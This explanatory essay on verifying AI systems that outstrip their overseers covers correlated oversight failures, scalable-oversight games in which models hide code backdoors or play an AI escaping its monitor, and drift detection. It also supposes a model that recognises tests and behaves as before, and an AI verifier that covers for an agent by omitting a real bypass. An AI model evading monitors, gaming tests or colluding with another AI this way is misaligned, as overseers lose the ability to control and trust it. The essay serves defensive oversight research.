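Rost argues that the checks on bankers stay independent of one another only because the gap in ability between bankers and legislators is modest. If an AI far exceeded its overseers, they couldn't follow its explanations, judge whether it had caused a good result, or tell when to replace it. These checks would weaken together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI. Rost finds this pattern in three of the six standards he applies: legitimacy, accountability, and freedom from arbitrary power. The other three, which concern correction, limits on scope, and resilience, have problems for different reasons.

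A verifier's different kinds of evidence could all fail for the same reason. Suppose it uses behavioural tests, an audit of internals and a review of the agent's written reasons, and each misses a staged division 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If all three fail whenever the examiners misunderstand the agent's goal, and only then, all three miss it 10% of the time.

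Rost distinguishes between systems people don't understand because their workings are secret and systems whose reasoning is beyond human ability to follow. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use a program called COMPAS to assess offenders' risk, with warnings about its limits, although its maker kept the workings secret. Disclosure would have let people understand COMPAS, since the program was simple. There would be no comparable remedy for an AI whose reasoning people were unable to follow. Such an AI might even be the only one able to tell whether the measures people use to judge it capture what they care about.

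Rost's argument is conceptual and has no data behind it. He considers the objection that his framework, which comes from democratic theory, was bound to reject an AI that citizens can't understand. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results under it, so it isn't designed to reject everything. That is reasonable, but his conclusion still depends heavily on the assumption that the AI is superior in nearly every respect that matters. Examiners who can't follow an AI's plan might still be able to see whether money has left a bank account. A bank that requires the monitor's signature doesn't need to understand the agent, so that check would not weaken along with the others.

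### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a gap in capability matters. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and a guard tries to prevent it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
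- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

They gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. In that system, the guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the guard's. With equal ratings the guard wins half the time, at a gap of 200 it wins 24%, and at a gap of 400 it wins 9%. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general rating of each model's ability, based on which models' answers people prefer.

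The results depended heavily on the game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Wargames showed a similar pattern. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot.

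Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give only a 66% chance overall. But smaller gaps between models are easier to oversee, and in some simulated games a chain did far better than a single overseer. At a general gap of 400 points, the best chains would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

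These percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines, and nobody has observed such a chain succeed or fail. The models were also playing assigned roles in simple games. The evidence that a large gap hurts oversight is therefore moderate, and the exact rates deserve little confidence. The differences between games may be more useful, because they suggest that the design of a check can matter as much as the examiner's ability.

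Detecting change seems to suit a weaker verifier particularly well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that an AI judge doesn't have to be more capable than a model to notice that the model has changed, because the judge's errors cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of a monitor's good decisions will flag about 10% again if the monitor hasn't changed, so a rise to 14% would be a sign of change. A verifier could use this method after each update to test whether an internal division has persisted. The method misses any change in the judge's blind spots, and it fails against a model that recognises the test and behaves as it did before.

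### Systems that outsiders can check

A capable system, or its developer, can reply that examiners don't need to understand everything the system could do if it restricts itself to what they can check. For example, the system might send only actions from a fixed list and attach a formal proof to any program it submits. The system would then do most of the work, because finding a proof can take great ability, while checking one requires only a simple program that confirms each step.

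This reply handles Rice's theorem well, because the theorem doesn't cover systems designed for checking, and it handles cost fairly well. It is weaker on properties that nobody can define. A proof that a program never opens a network connection doesn't help if the danger is in what the program calculates. The restrictions also reduce what the agent can do, and a company whose competitors don't accept such limits may not want to adopt them.

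The verifier should choose the form of the evidence before the system produces any. Otherwise a very capable system could search through many designs for one with a flaw that its examiners are likely to miss. An explanation of the system's internals is a poor substitute for restricting the design, because conflicting explanations can fit the same network equally well. A zero-knowledge proof can show what a network computed without revealing its weights, which weakens secrecy as an excuse for refusing to provide evidence.

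A company's refusal to accept a checkable gateway is evidence that its division is staged, but the evidence is weaker when the gateway would be a greater burden. Suppose the burden is small, so that 80% of companies with a genuine division would accept a gateway, compared with 20% of companies with a staged one. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and lowers a verifier's confidence that the division is genuine from 50% to 20%. If the gateway would slow the product so much that only 30% of companies with a genuine division would accept it, and still 20% of those with a staged one, a refusal would lower that confidence from 50% to only about 47%.

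### Using other AIs as verifiers

Outsiders could also close the gap by using an AI as capable as the one they want to examine. They would then have to ask the same question about the verifying AI, which might share the other system's blind spots or have its own reasons to give a false report.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding more supervisors never ends the problem, because the top one always has no supervisor. If a supervisor is weaker than the system it audits, it can see only part of what that system does and will miss some violations. One strong enough to see everything is itself a general AI, so someone has to certify it too.

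His theorem is narrower than this conclusion. It assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a verifier can use an AI with fixed weights and check the hash of those weights. It also concerns certificates that are never wrong, which few people expect of any safety measure. As the graph example shows, a weaker supervisor need not miss anything if it can ask the right questions. But his argument does apply to a verifier who simply asks a stronger AI for its opinion and believes the answer.

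Xu's research gives a small example of that mistake. Two leading language models reviewed an early version of the benchmark and approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have used that pattern to spot leaks. The flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings. The two models had agreed completely, but agreement is weak evidence when models often make the same errors.

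A verifier can avoid much of the problem by asking an AI for evidence that people can check for themselves. If the AI claims that an agent can bypass its monitor, it can supply the exact steps, and the verifier can repeat them on a test system to see whether the action gets past the monitor. The AI's motives then don't matter. A formal proof that a gateway has no bypass works the same way, provided the verifier trusts the proof checker and has read the statement being proved.

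A report that the AI searched and found nothing is harder to check. The verifier can plant 20 bypasses and count how many the AI reports. If it reports only five, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If it reports 19, the verifier has good reason to think the search was competent, at least for bypasses like the planted ones. An AI trying to protect the agent could still report every bypass that looked planted and leave out a real one.
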